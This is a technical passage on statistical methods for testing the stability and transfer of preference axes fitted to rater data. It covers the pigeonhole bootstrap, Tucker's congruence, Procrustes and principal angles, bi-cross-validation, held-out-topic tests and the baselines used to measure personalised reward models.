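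After drawing topics, one can also draw items again within each topic. Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, cite McCullagh for the view that this second draw is conservative and unnecessary. In the example, adding it gives 0.286, which is closer to the truth than 0.22, but only because its excess happens to offset the shortfall from having so few topics.

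The small number of topics is a more serious limit. Drawing five times from five topics with replacement can produce only 126 different collections, since order doesn't matter, and about one resample in 26 reproduces the original data. Running 500 repeats would therefore mean fitting many of the same datasets repeatedly. Drawing a topic twice also brings back the duplicate problem, because all eight of its items are copied. If the analyst drops the copies, only 31 different sets of topics are possible.

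With only five topics, it is better to leave out each topic in turn, then each pair, than to draw topics at random. This takes five refits for the single topics and ten for the pairs. The results won't support a precise error bar, but they will show which topic an axis depends on. PRISM's 22 topics allow about a trillion different draws, so repeated draws aren't a problem there, although 22 is still a small sample of the things people might discuss with a chatbot.

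### Resampling raters and items together

Item resampling treats the raters as fixed, just as ordinary error bars treat the items as fixed. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap varies both. It draws raters and items separately, each with replacement, and keeps the original judgements that the drawn raters made of the drawn items. If Ana is drawn twice and the item about faith three times, her judgement of that item appears six times in the new table.

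Owen analysed the method for an average over N judgements, each of which is the sum of a rater effect with variance A, an item effect with variance B and a remainder with variance E. Pick a judgement at random. Let a be the average number of judgements by the same rater, and b the average number on the same item, counting the judgement itself. Then, approximately,

true variance = (aA + bB + E) / N

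drawing single judgements = (A + B + E) / N

pigeonhole bootstrap = ((a + 2)A + (b + 2)B + 3E) / N

Resampling single judgements, the naive method, greatly understates the variance of the average judgement because judgements of the same item tend to be correlated. In a set of about 100 million Netflix film ratings, it understated the contribution of differences between raters by a factor of about 646 and that of differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. For a full table of 1,000 raters and 40 items, with rater, item and residual variances all equal to 1, the true variance of the average is 0.026. The naive method gives 0.000075, while the pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples raters and items separately, comes within about 2% of the true value.

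The pigeonhole bootstrap isn't exact, and McCullagh proved that no method of this kind can be. In a full table, the formula that correctly estimates the variance of the average adds the observed variation between raters to the observed variation between items, then subtracts the noise once because it inflates both. This subtraction can make the estimate negative on some datasets, and McCullagh showed that every other formula of this type that converges on the right value can also give a negative estimate. But the spread of a set of bootstrap averages can never be negative, so no resampling scheme that picks rows and columns without regard to the judgements in them can match a correct formula. The pigeonhole bootstrap in effect adds the noise where the correct formula subtracts it, so it counts the noise three times.

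This overestimate matters little when rater and item effects are large. When both are close to zero, the estimated variance is three times too large. Owen mentions subtracting twice the naive variance as a correction, but the result can be negative, and he suggests that a slightly wide spread is often acceptable.

Fitting a value basis begins by removing what raters share on each item, and comparing two responses also removes each rater's general generosity, so what is left falls largely under E. Owen shows that E can also include a sum of rater weights times item loadings, so the method works without knowing the number of axes. But this puts the disagreement that a basis describes in the term that the method triples. Owen's formulas are also for an average, and an axis is a far more complicated quantity. He acknowledges this gap, and argues for starting with averages because a method that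 fails on them shouldn't be trusted with anything harder. His results don't show how wide the spread of an axis should be.

The pigeonhole bootstrap also produces duplicate columns because it draws items with replacement. Owen and Eckles's version avoids them by giving every rater and every item its own random weight, then weighting each judgement by the product of the two. This version can include a third crossed factor, such as the language model that wrote the response, but the worst overstatement then grows from three times to seven.

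Humphrey and Swingley avoid such methods in practice because they find them too conservative, and instead resample only the factor with more levels. In most preference datasets that would be the raters, so following their rule would leave the dependence on items untested.

In PRISM, each prompt belongs to one rater, so prompts and raters can't vary independently. Different people raised some of the same topics, so drawing raters and topics instead is workable. This leaves each rater with an average of only about three and a half of their roughly five conversations, so their weights will be rough.

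### Item stability in bootstrap exploratory graph analysis

Psychologists often report a statistic called "item stability", which is usually computed by varying the sample of people while keeping the questions the same. *Estimating the Stability of Psychological Dimensions via Bootstrap Exploratory Graph Analysis* (Christensen and Golino, 2021) introduced the method behind it. Exploratory graph analysis draws a network in which the points are questions and the links are partial correlations, meaning the association between two questions that remains after accounting for all the others. An algorithm then sorts densely linked questions into groups, and each group counts as a dimension. The bootstrap version resamples the people with replacement, or simulates new people from the observed correlations, and repeats the analysis, typically 500 times. An item's stability is the share of repeats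 in which it lands in its original group.

*A network psychometric analysis of maths anxiety factors in Italian psychology students* (Franchino, Ciringione and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 324 students' ratings of how anxious they would feel in 23 situations. It found four groups of questions. Over 500 repeats, the questions about watching or listening to someone else do maths had a stability of 1.00. The four questions in a group about everyday sums with money each had a stability of 0.53, well below the level of about 0.7 that Christensen and Golino recommend. Franchino and colleagues suggest that students who rarely use cash no longer react consistently to such situations, which is plausible but untested.

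The perfect score means that other samples of similar students would probably produce the same group from the same 23 questions, though other questions might not. Franchino and colleagues also looked for redundant questions and found seven overlapping pairs, three of which were about watching or listening to maths. Some of that group's stability may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing more than once, which resampling students can't reveal. Resampling the questions could, but 23 is a small number to sample from. A random 11 of them would include at least three of the four money questions only about a quarter of the time, so the money group would usually disappear even if it were real.

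Christensen and Golino give an example of how much the choice of questions can matter. They analysed a questionnaire on autism-related traits that 5,659 parents of autistic children had filled in. Four dimensions appeared in 351 of 500 repeats and three in the other 149. The unstable dimension consisted of seven questions about difficulty in social situations. After Christensen and Golino removed those seven, three dimensions appeared in 99% of repeats. The parents were the same both times, so the change from four dimensions to three came entirely from the choice of questions. The 99% is somewhat inflated, because they used the same data to choose which questions to remove.

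## Comparing the axes from different refits

The same axis often appears in different positions in different refits, so the first axis from one refit may not match the first axis from the next. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, drew 1,000 subsets of people who had answered the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Each subset contained one person from each of 4,460 families. Nearly half of those families had only one member in the study, so the subsets overlapped heavily. The five personality factors were clear in most subsets, yet in 449 of them the factors came in a different order from the first subset.

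### Order, sign and rotation

Most fitting methods list axes by size, so two axes of similar size easily swap places. Signs are arbitrary too. If every loading on an axis changes sign and every rater's weight on it does the same, the products stay as they were. *Bayesian integrative factor analysis methods, with application in nutrition and genomics data* (2025) describes reordering and sign flips as special cases of a wider ambiguity. Let R be any K × K matrix that has an inverse, and replace V by VR and each rater's weights wᵤ by R⁻¹wᵤ. Then

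(VR)(R⁻¹wᵤ) = V(RR⁻¹)wᵤ = Vwᵤ

e(x, y) · (VR)(R⁻¹wᵤ) = e(x, y) · Vwᵤ = rᵤ(x, y)

All rewards and predicted choices stay the same. R can swap, flip, turn or stretch the axes, or tilt them towards one another.

The four imaginary raters from the first table show how this affects interpretation. Describing their disagreements took two axes, one for bluntness and one for faith. The table below shows both axes scaled to length 1 and then rotated by 45 degrees.

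| Axis | Blunt criticism | Gentle comment | Faith consolation | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Faith | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| First turned axis | 0.63 | −0.32 | 0.71 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| Second turned axis | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.71 | 0.17 | 3.00 |

Both pairs of axes reproduce Ana's disagreements (+2, −1, +2) and Ben's (+2, −1, −2), so the ratings are no reason to prefer one description of them over the other. An analyst using the original axes would say that Ana and Ben share a taste for bluntness and differ on faith, but with the turned axes might call Ana a "blunt and religious" type and Ben a "blunt and secular" type.

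The penalties in a fitting procedure don't always narrow the choice of axes. Eldagla and colleagues use penalties that don't, because these depend only on products of V with the weights. They note that a suitable R can therefore give a column any similarity to any concept without changing a single prediction. If a penalty instead applies separately to the squared entries of V and the squared weights, stretching the axes changes the penalty, but turning or reflecting them doesn't. LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which prevents sign flips. Its columns can still swap places, and they can move without changing any reward as long as every rater's direction remains a weighted average of them.

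Analysts usually choose the axes by convention. The most common convention, varimax, rotates the axes until each has a few large loadings and many small ones. When Eldagla and colleagues need interpretable axes, they apply varimax to the main directions in which raters deviate from the average. Such a convention makes refits easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the raters' values are actually divided along those axes.

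### Tucker's congruence coefficient

The standard measure of similarity between two axes is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the loadings of item j on the two axes, then

φ(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σⱼ aⱼ² · Σⱼ bⱼ²)

The congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings. It is 1 for identical patterns, even if every loading in one list is twice the matching loading in the other, and −1 for exactly opposite patterns. In the example, the first turned axis has a congruence of 0.71 with both the bluntness axis and the faith axis. Cyril Burt proposed the coefficient in 1948, and Ledyard Tucker made it popular in 1951.

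Researchers usually call a congruence of 0.85 to 0.94 fair similarity and treat axes as equal at 0.95 or above. A congruence of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees between the axes, and 0.95 to about 18 degrees. Lovik and colleagues trace these cut-offs to 2006 work by Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge, which compared the coefficient with experts' opinions of how similar pairs of factors were. The cut-offs are therefore based on expert judgments of similarity and don't measure how well one axis would predict in place of the other. Other proposed cut-offs have ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, which discusses how to compare the personalities of groups of chimpanzees, treats any value below 0.85 as no similarity, while Lovik and colleagues describe everything between 0.80 and 1 as a grey area.

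In their data, congruence ranged from 0.47 to almost 1 among pairs of factors that their methods matched correctly, in samples that shared many of the same people. They concluded that no single cut-off would work in all situations.

High congruence can also hide a change that matters. Suppose ten items load equally on an axis in one refit, and one of them drops to zero in the next. The congruence is still 0.95, but if the lost item was the only one about politics, the two axes support quite different claims. Fischer and Karl (2019) similarly note in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* that the usual exploratory method for comparing factors across cultures gives an overall impression of similarity and does not typically examine individual items.

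The congruence coefficient, unlike an ordinary correlation, does not subtract the average loading, so mostly positive loadings inflate it. Lovik and colleagues cite an example with only positive loadings in which no reordering of the items could bring the congruence below 0.67. When raters score responses one at a time, their general generosity produces an axis with mostly positive loadings, which will look stable in almost any refit.

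Lovik and colleagues suggest replacing each product in the numerator with its absolute value, which protects against reversed signs. In their personality data, this cut the number of mismatched factors from 99 to 1. The change is riskier for a value basis, because much of an axis's meaning depends on its pattern of signs. Loadings of 2 and −1 on the two essay items describe a taste for bluntness, while loadings of 2 and 1 describe a rater who likes both comments. The ordinary coefficient between these axes is 0.6, but the modified one is 1, the same as for identical axes.

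### Matching the axes, and how matching inflates agreement

Two refits with three axes can be lined up in 48 ways, because there are six possible orders and eight combinations of signs. With eight axes there are more than ten million ways, but the analyst doesn't have to try them all. The analyst computes the congruence of every axis in one refit with every axis in the other, ignores the signs, and uses a standard assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The analyst then flips the sign of any matched axis with a negative congruence, along with the signs of the raters' weights on it.

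When there are many refits, their axes all need to be aligned to a common reference. *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* (2026) uses an algorithm by Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras that applies varimax to every version of the axes, finds the order and signs that best match a reference, updates the reference and repeats. The full-data fit is a convenient starting reference, but it shares items with every refit, so agreement with it will look better than agreement between two refits.

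Procrustes rotation goes further and lets the axes turn. (Procrustes was the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed.) If A and B contain the loadings from two refits, with a row for each item and a column for each axis, the method looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖AQ − B‖²

which is the sum of squared differences between the turned loadings and the target. The singular value decomposition AᵀB = USWᵀ gives the answer, Q = UWᵀ. Q keeps perpendicular axes perpendicular, which, as *On Great Ape Personality Structure* explains, guards against overfitting. Applied to the example, Procrustes rotation undoes the 45-degree turn and raises both congruences from 0.71 to 1.

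All of these methods choose the alignment that makes the refits look most alike, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. Ten Berge warned in *A comparison of factor-matching techniques* that factors which agree after matching may only reflect "capitalization on chance". If two sets of five perpendicular axes point in random directions over the same 40 items, the congruence between an axis from one set and an axis from the other averages 0. Flipping the negative ones raises the average to 0.13, and also picking the best of five partners for each axis raises it to 0.25. Procrustes rotation raises it to about 0.30. With ten items instead of 40, Procrustes rotation gives an average of about 0.63 for unrelated axes.

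Matching also pairs an axis with its closest counterpart when no good match exists. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, ran a factor analysis on the wording of 50 personality statements and compared the result with factors from 874,434 people's answers. The congruence of each wording-based factor with its best match ranged from 0.92 for Openness to 0.52 for Agreeableness. Two of the factors mixed most of the Extraversion statements with five about Agreeableness, so there was no clean match.

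Some researchers allow for chance with a lower cut-off. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* cites a simulation in which values above 0.73 were unlikely to come from sampling error alone, and a study of real data that set the cut-off at about 0.75. It adopts 0.75 for self-ratings on 321 adjectives. But the chance level depends on the numbers of items and axes, so a cut-off from one design may not suit another. Running the same matching on refits of shuffled data is better. When two refits share items, the analyst can also choose the rotation on half of the shared items and compute congruence on the rest, which brings the average congruence for unrelated axes back to zero.

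The sport study also shows that an axis can look unstable because the basis has the wrong number of axes. The study randomly split its 555 respondents in half 500 times and compared the halves after Procrustes rotation. The weakest axis had an average congruence of 0.73 when the basis had three axes and 0.84 when it had four. A likely explanation is that two real dimensions were similar in size, so the third of three axes captured one dimension in one half and the other dimension in the other half.

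### Principal angles between subspaces

To check whether two refits found the same subspace, the analyst can skip matching axes and use principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has none left. To compute the angles, the analyst replaces each refit's axes with perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the same subspace, and puts them in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles.

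An angle of 0 degrees means both subspaces contain the same direction, and 90 degrees means one contains a direction perpendicular to every direction in the other. In the example both angles are 0, because every weighted sum of the turned axes is also a weighted sum of the originals. A pair of axes can therefore fall below every common cut-off for congruence and still span the same subspace. If the second refit had found bluntness and an unrelated axis of humour, the angles would have been 0 and 90.

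Reporting all the angles is best because an average can hide a dimension that did not reappear. For example, angles of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 85 degrees would mean that four dimensions reappeared and one did not. A small number of items can also force some agreement. Two sets of six axes over ten items must share at least two dimensions, even if the raters clicked at random.

For perpendicular axes of length 1, the average congruence after Procrustes rotation equals the average cosine of the principal angles, so it compares subspaces. A high value shows that raters differ within the same small space in both refits. It can't show that both refits found a particular axis independently, such as "religious to secular", because the rotation can rebuild that axis from any set of axes spanning the same space. A claim about a named axis needs a stricter comparison, in which the analyst applies the same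 rotation rule to each refit and then changes only the order and signs of the axes.

Refits often differ in the number of axes as well. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026) compared how listeners in Argentina, Italy and Japan rated music on twelve descriptors, such as "sweet" and "sad". When two countries had different numbers of factors, it used the smaller number for the comparison. Principal angles do the same automatically. Either method can hide a dimension that only one refit found. For example, if a two-dimensional subspace lies inside a three-dimensional one, both principal angles are 0. Reports of the angles therefore have to include the number of axes in each refit.

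### Halves with no items in common

Congruence multiplies two loadings of the same item, so it can't compare loadings from two halves that share no items. ten Berge noted that matching factors requires either the same variables or the same people. An item split keeps the same people, so the factors can still be matched through them.

Each half gives a table with a row for every rater and a column for every axis. The columns of both tables depend on an arbitrary R, so correlating column 1 with column 1 is no better than comparing loadings by position. Canonical correlation instead finds a weighted sum of each table's columns such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across raters, then the next such pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The choice of R doesn't affect these correlations. Once each column has an average of zero, they are the cosines of the principal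 angles between the two tables' column spaces.

The same chance levels apply here, with the number of raters replacing the number of items. For five axes and unrelated halves, the average canonical correlation is about 0.30 with 40 raters and about 0.06 with 1,000. Noise in the raters' weights lowers the correlation, even for a sound axis. For the sound axis on eight items, the weights correlate at only 0.57 between halves. If the two halves are equally reliable, the formula 2r/(1 + r) converts the correlation r between them into the reliability of the full set, so 0.57 becomes 0.73.

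Psychologists use a related method called comparability analysis, which scores the same people with two factor solutions and correlates the scores. McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, applied it to 229 adults and found support for no more than five factors.

Correlated weights don't prove that the axes have the same content. Suppose one half contains the questions on religion and the other the questions on abortion. Religious raters may tend to oppose abortion, so the weights would correlate even though one axis concerns faith and the other a policy. The correlation might be enough for predicting how people will judge a response, but anyone naming the dimension would still have to read the items that load on it.

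With a reward basis, the analyst can also apply congruence and principal angles to the columns of V when the two halves have no items in common, because both halves use the same embedding. The analyst should compare the directions of the raters' deviations, Vδᵤ, and leave out the population direction. Both halves will probably recover much of what raters share, so including the population direction would make the individual directions look alike even if the deviations were pure noise.

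### Comparing vectors and comparing scores

Two directions in an embedding can have a cosine near 0 and still rank responses in nearly the same order. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that rises with a response's politeness and one that rises with its use of hedges such as "perhaps". Fitting a rater's direction on one half of the items gives (1, 0), which rewards politeness, and fitting it on the other half gives (0, 1), which rewards hedging. The cosine between these directions is 0, but if polite responses usually hedge, so that the two numbers correlate at 0.9 across pairs of responses, the rewards from the two directions also correlate at 0.9.

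In general, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embedding differences Δ, which records how much each number varies from pair to pair and how the numbers vary together. The correlation between the scores that directions v₁ and v₂ give to those pairs is

v₁ · Σv₂ / √((v₁ · Σv₁)(v₂ · Σv₂))

This equals the ordinary cosine for every pair of directions only if all the numbers in the embeddings vary equally and independently. Real embeddings are far from meeting this condition. Yanitski and Westbury report an average cosine of about 0.57 between statements from different personality domains, although the cosine between unrelated meanings should ideally be near 0. Some of that similarity probably comes from a component that all the embeddings share. That component cancels when a reward model subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, but correlations among the remaining numbers do not.

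Directions in which the responses hardly vary can also lower the cosine between two refits while barely changing the scores. The fitted vector's component along such a direction has almost no effect on the predictions, so its value depends on the penalty, the starting values and chance variation in the data. When a vector of 4,096 numbers is fitted to a few thousand comparisons, there may be many such directions. Eldagla and colleagues measured a case of this kind for the population direction, though they split the raters and not the items.

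The similarity between random vectors is not a useful standard here either. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance even though it means the vectors are 78 degrees apart.

If the analyst wants to use the basis to predict choices, the relevant test is whether the scores agree. The vectors must agree too if the analyst wants to say which concept a direction represents, since a reader of the first half's vector would have reported politeness and a reader of the second half's would have reported hedging.

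How closely the scores agree also depends on which responses the analyst scores. Using items from either half favours the basis fitted to that half, so the responses should come from a third set. Even then, the result holds only for responses whose features are correlated in the same way. If hedging in medical answers reflects real uncertainty more than politeness, the two directions that agreed on everyday advice will rank medical answers differently.

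## Testing predictions on unseen topics and task types

Two refits can agree on a dimension that doesn't predict new judgements. Held-out-topic transfer tests the predictions directly, but the name covers two tests of very different difficulty. In the weaker test, the model learns how items on the held-out topic divide people from judgements others have already made. It then predicts new raters' judgements of those items from their judgements on other topics. In the stricter test, the model has no judgements on the held-out topic and must rely on the text of the items.

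Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, ran versions of both on the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972. They reduced 3,699 questions to two possible answers each and used responses from 68,846 people. Their model represents each question, respondent and survey year with its own set of 50 numbers. A language model computes each question's numbers from its text, while each respondent's numbers are learned from their answers. The table shows how well the model predicted the answers they removed, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

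| Answers removed before fitting | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random single answers | 0.868 |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | 0.862 |
| Everyone's answers to a question in all years | 0.701 |

The second row corresponds to the weaker test, because each survey year has different respondents and people in other years had answered the question. The third row corresponds to the stricter test, but it covers new questions rather than new topics, because Kim and Lee removed questions at random and left others on the same subject in the training data.

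Related questions might also have made the second task easy, so Kim and Lee tested this by removing whole modules, which are sets of questions on one theme. The predicted share of people agreeing was still within five percentage points of the true share in 73% of cases, compared with 74% before. But this test only covers averages across the public, and predictions about individuals could have become less accurate without changing the result.

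Results on the stricter test depend heavily on how the model represents text. When Kim and Lee replaced their language model, Alpaca-7B, with GPT-J-6B, the AUC for entirely new questions fell from 0.701 to 0.661, and with the much smaller RoBERTa-large it fell to 0.573. The respondents and questions were the same each time. A basis can therefore fail the stricter test because the embedding doesn't capture what the new items have in common with the old ones, even if people's values carry over to the new topic. Running both tests helps locate the problem, because if the weaker test succeeds and the stricter one fails, the cause is probably the text representation or the function that turns it into loadings.

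### Bi-cross-validation

The weaker test is simplest with a crossed design. *Bi-Cross-Validation of the SVD and the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Owen and Perry, 2009) develops a method that holds out some rows and some columns at the same time. If the held-out raters are in the top rows and the held-out items are in the left columns, the table divides into four blocks.

| | Held-out items | Other items |
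|---|---|---|
| **Held-out raters** | A | B |
| **Other raters** | C | D |

The method predicts A from the other three blocks:

predicted A = B · D⁺ · C

Here D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, which plays the part of an inverse for tables that don't have one.

Take a case with one axis and no noise, where every cell is a rater's weight times an item's loading. The two raters in D have weights of 1 and −1, and the held-out rater has a weight of 2. The two familiar items have loadings of 2 and 1, and the held-out item has a loading of 3. The blocks are then

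D = (2, 1) for the first rater and (−2, −1) for the second

B = (4, 2)

C = 3 for the first rater and −3 for the second

Multiplying B by D⁺ gives (1, −1), so the held-out rater's answers to the familiar items equal the first rater's minus the second's, and indeed (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2). Subtracting the second rater's answer to the new item from the first's gives a prediction of 3 − (−3) = 6. This matches the true value, which is the held-out rater's weight times the new item's loading, 2 × 3 = 6. The calculation used only the cells of the table, so the order, sign and rotation of the axes don't affect it.

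Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the table has no noise and D has as many dimensions as the whole table. Real judgements are noisy, so Owen and Perry first use the singular value decomposition to reduce D to its k strongest dimensions. In the example, suppose the −1 in D comes out as −0.9, the 2 in B as 2.5, and the −3 in C as −2.5. The prediction is 5.8, still close to 6, if the analyst keeps one dimension of D, but 8.5 if the analyst keeps both. The second dimension consists entirely of the small error in D, and the pseudo-inverse divides by that dimension's size, which is close to zero.

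To choose k, the analyst divides the raters into groups and the items into groups, holds out each combination of a rater group and an item group in turn, and adds up the squared errors:

BCV(k) = Σ ‖A − B · D₍ₖ₎⁺ · C‖²

where D₍ₖ₎ is D reduced to k dimensions. The k with the smallest total wins. For a transfer test, each group of items should be a whole topic or several whole topics.

If the table contains each rater's disagreements with the item averages, then k = 0 means predicting no disagreement. BCV(0) is the error from predicting the item average for every rater, and 1 − BCV(k)/BCV(0) is the share of that error removed by using information about the rater. The item averages have to come only from the raters in C and D, because including the held-out raters leaks part of A into the prediction.

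### How much to hold out

Small holdouts tend to select too many axes and large holdouts too few. Owen and Perry simulated 60 tables of 1,000 rows by 1,000 columns, where they knew how many axes would best recover the true signal. Holding out half the rows and half the columns selected that number all 60 times. In one set of ten tables, the signal had 50 dimensions of equal size, but there was so much noise that the best estimate used no axes. Holdouts of 200 by 200 still selected about 43 on average. In another set, the dimensions shrank steadily in size and five axes were best, but holdouts of 800 by 800 selected four.

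Owen and Perry recommend splitting the rows and the columns into two or three groups each. Two groups worked less well in a smaller simulation with 50 rows, 40 columns and ten equal dimensions, probably because half of such a table is small compared with ten dimensions. When many people have all judged the same set of items, the set is often about that small, so holding out a fifth of the items at a time may be safer than holding out half.

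Tables of raters by items also tend to be long and narrow, which Owen and Perry expect to make both kinds of mistake more likely. Their theory gives the cost of one unnecessary axis when the table is pure noise with a variance of 1. If D has m rows and n columns, the expected squared error per cell rises from 1 to about

1 + 1/(√m + √n)²

For 1,000 raters and 40 items, with half of each held out, the increase is only 0.14%. BCV(k) should therefore be nearly flat beyond the best k, and analysts shouldn't give much weight to small differences there.

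The totals are better for choosing k, the number of axes, than for reporting how accurate the basis is. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) shows that bi-cross-validation gives a biased estimate of prediction error, though the bias is small when the signal is strong and the holdouts are small. But larger holdouts tend to be better for choosing k, so the analyst may want to use one holdout size to choose k and another to estimate the error.

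People can differ in many ways even when k is small. In the noisy simulation, each of the 50 dimensions had twice the strength needed to detect it, yet the best estimate left out all of them. Owen and Wang (2015), who extended the method to variables with unequal noise in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, call such dimensions "harmful" because they are strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate well, so including them adds more error than it removes. The same dimensions might become useful with more data.

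### Dimensions that occur only in the held-out block

Owen and Perry's proof requires D to contain every dimension in the table, and holding out a topic can easily break this condition. In the earlier example, four imaginary raters scored two comments on an essay and a consolation that appeals to faith. If we hold out Ana and the consolation, the essay scores of Ben, Chloe and Dev contain the bluntness axis but not the faith axis. Ana scored both essay comments exactly as Ben did, so the method predicts that she will also score the consolation as he did, at 2, but she gave it a 6. The average of the other three raters' scores, 3.3, would have been a closer prediction.

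Owen and Perry consider it an advantage to miss a "dimension" that consists of one odd cell, because that cell cannot be predicted from the rest of the table. For analysts who worry about missing real but narrow dimensions, they suggest multiplying the table by random rotations, which spreads every dimension across all the rows and columns. This would invalidate a topic test, because every column would then be a mixture of all the topics.

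Whether the blindness is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to check whether a basis learned from essay feedback predicts reactions to religious consolation, the bad prediction for Ana correctly shows that it does not. If the analyst is choosing the number of axes for a basis that will also cover religion, holding out the whole topic gives too few axes. Holding out random groups of items works better for that choice, because some religious items stay in D.

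### The stricter test, step by step

The stricter test needs a reward basis, with axes V, shared weights w̄, personal deviations δᵤ and embedding differences Δ.

1. Remove every item on one topic, along with everyone's judgements of those items.
2. Use the other topics to choose the number of axes and the penalties, then fit V and w̄.
3. Freeze V and w̄.
4. Estimate each rater's δᵤ from their judgements on the other topics.
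5. Compute Δ · V · (w̄ + δᵤ) for each held-out comparison and check it against the rater's choice.
6. Put the topic back, remove the next one, and start again.

Eldagla and colleagues carried out most of these steps in an experiment on new raters. They fitted the model to 140 people, froze V and w̄, and then estimated only δᵤ for 60 other people, using 5 to 50 comparisons each. Their split could leave the same topics in both groups' data. Repeating the experiment with whole topics held out would test new people and new topics together, which is closest to what a developer faces when a new user raises a new topic.

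Step 4 determines which claim the test supports. Suppose Ana likes blunt criticism of her essays but wants gentle advice about her children. One bluntness axis describes her well on both topics, but her weight on it is positive for essays and negative for parenting. Weights estimated from her essay judgements will therefore predict her parenting judgements worse than using no personal weights. The analyst can detect this by keeping V frozen, re-estimating her weights from a few of her parenting judgements, and testing the predictions on the rest. If these predictions succeed where the original ones failed, the axis carried over to the new topic but Ana's position on it did not. The result would still support using the axes to describe disagreement, though a system would have to relearn each person's position for each topic.

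*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that differences between the people labeling the material were specific to particular topics. Six people labeled material as anti-immigrant or not. In the main phase, the strictest applied the label to 37% of items and the most lenient to 16%, which looks like a general difference in strictness until the results are broken down by topic.

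### Holding out task types

To test transfer between task types, the analyst follows the same steps but holds out one task type, keeping the same topics in the training and test sets. With enough data, the analyst can then hold out a task type and a topic together and see how much further the score falls.

The held-out data can differ from the training data in the kind of judgement as well as the kind of request. For example, the training data might be choices between two responses, and the held-out data might be ratings of harm from 1 to 5. The reward may not be on the same scale as the ratings, so the analyst should check whether it ranks each rater's items correctly. Checking this separately for each rater also removes the effect of differences in overall strictness, which choices between two responses can't reveal.

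*PersRM-R1* (2025) tests a personalised reward model on genres of writing that were absent from its training data. The paper takes the good results as evidence that the model learned principles of personal preference and did not just overfit to the training topics. However, the model also receives a few examples of what each person likes. If those examples come from the new genre, the test resembles re-estimating Ana's weights on parenting. It would then show that the model can adapt to a new genre, but not that a person's preferences in one genre predict their preferences in another.

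### What to compare the score with

Accuracy on raw judgements mostly measures how well a model predicts the majority. If four out of five raters prefer the same response in every comparison, a model that ignores who is answering can reach 80%. The relevant quantity is the personalisation gain:

personalisation gain = score with w̄ + δᵤ − score with w̄ alone

Accuracy can also stay the same when there is a real gain, because it only changes when the personal weights reverse a prediction. Suppose the population direction gives one response a lead of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and a rater's personal weights reduce the lead to 1, or 0.73. Both models predict the same choice, so their accuracy is the same. If the rater chooses that response 73% of the time, the personal model is better, and its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.58,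 compared with 0.66 for the population model. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

Several baselines are useful, and beating each one means something different.

| Baseline | What it means to beat it |
|---|---|
| The most frequent label | The model makes use of the items |
| The pretrained reward model | Fitting to the new data helped |
| The population direction | Knowing the rater helps |
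| Another rater's weights | The weights fit this rater in particular |
| Weights predicted from demographics | The weights contain more than group membership |

The most frequent label is the weakest of these baselines. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which one task was to predict individual annotators' labels for irony, sarcasm and other features of text. The organisers provided only a random baseline and a most-frequent-label baseline, which they kept simple to avoid discouraging participants. A system can beat both without using any information about the annotators, by predicting the label most people would give each text.

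The competition's other task was to predict the distribution of labels for each text. This task is a poor substitute for predicting individuals, because errors about different people can cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the correct overall share of 50%.

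A score above chance is also not enough to claim transfer. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the population direction fitted on PRISM to Community Alignment, it picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time. The pretrained reward model did better without any fitting, at 63.6%, and a direction fitted on Community Alignment itself scored 70.5%. Some of what the PRISM direction captured did carry over, since its scores correlated at 0.61 with those of the direction fitted on Community Alignment.

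The population baseline must be strong. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted a single direction with ordinary logistic regression, and it scored 64.9% on Community Alignment, more than five points below the 70.5% of their population direction. Both directions ignore who the rater is, so a personalised model compared with the weaker one could show a five-point gain even if the personal weights contributed nothing. Setting every δᵤ to zero in the fitted model avoids this problem, but the analyst should also fit a separate shared model, with its own penalties, and use whichever scores higher as the baseline.

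Another rater's weights are an easier baseline to beat than the population direction. Let τ² be the variance of raters' disagreement with the population direction, and suppose that two raters' disagreements are unrelated. Predicting no disagreement gives an average squared error of τ², while predicting one rater's disagreement from the other's gives 2τ², even if the analyst knows the other's exactly. Personal weights could therefore clearly beat another rater's weights and still be too noisy to improve on the population direction.

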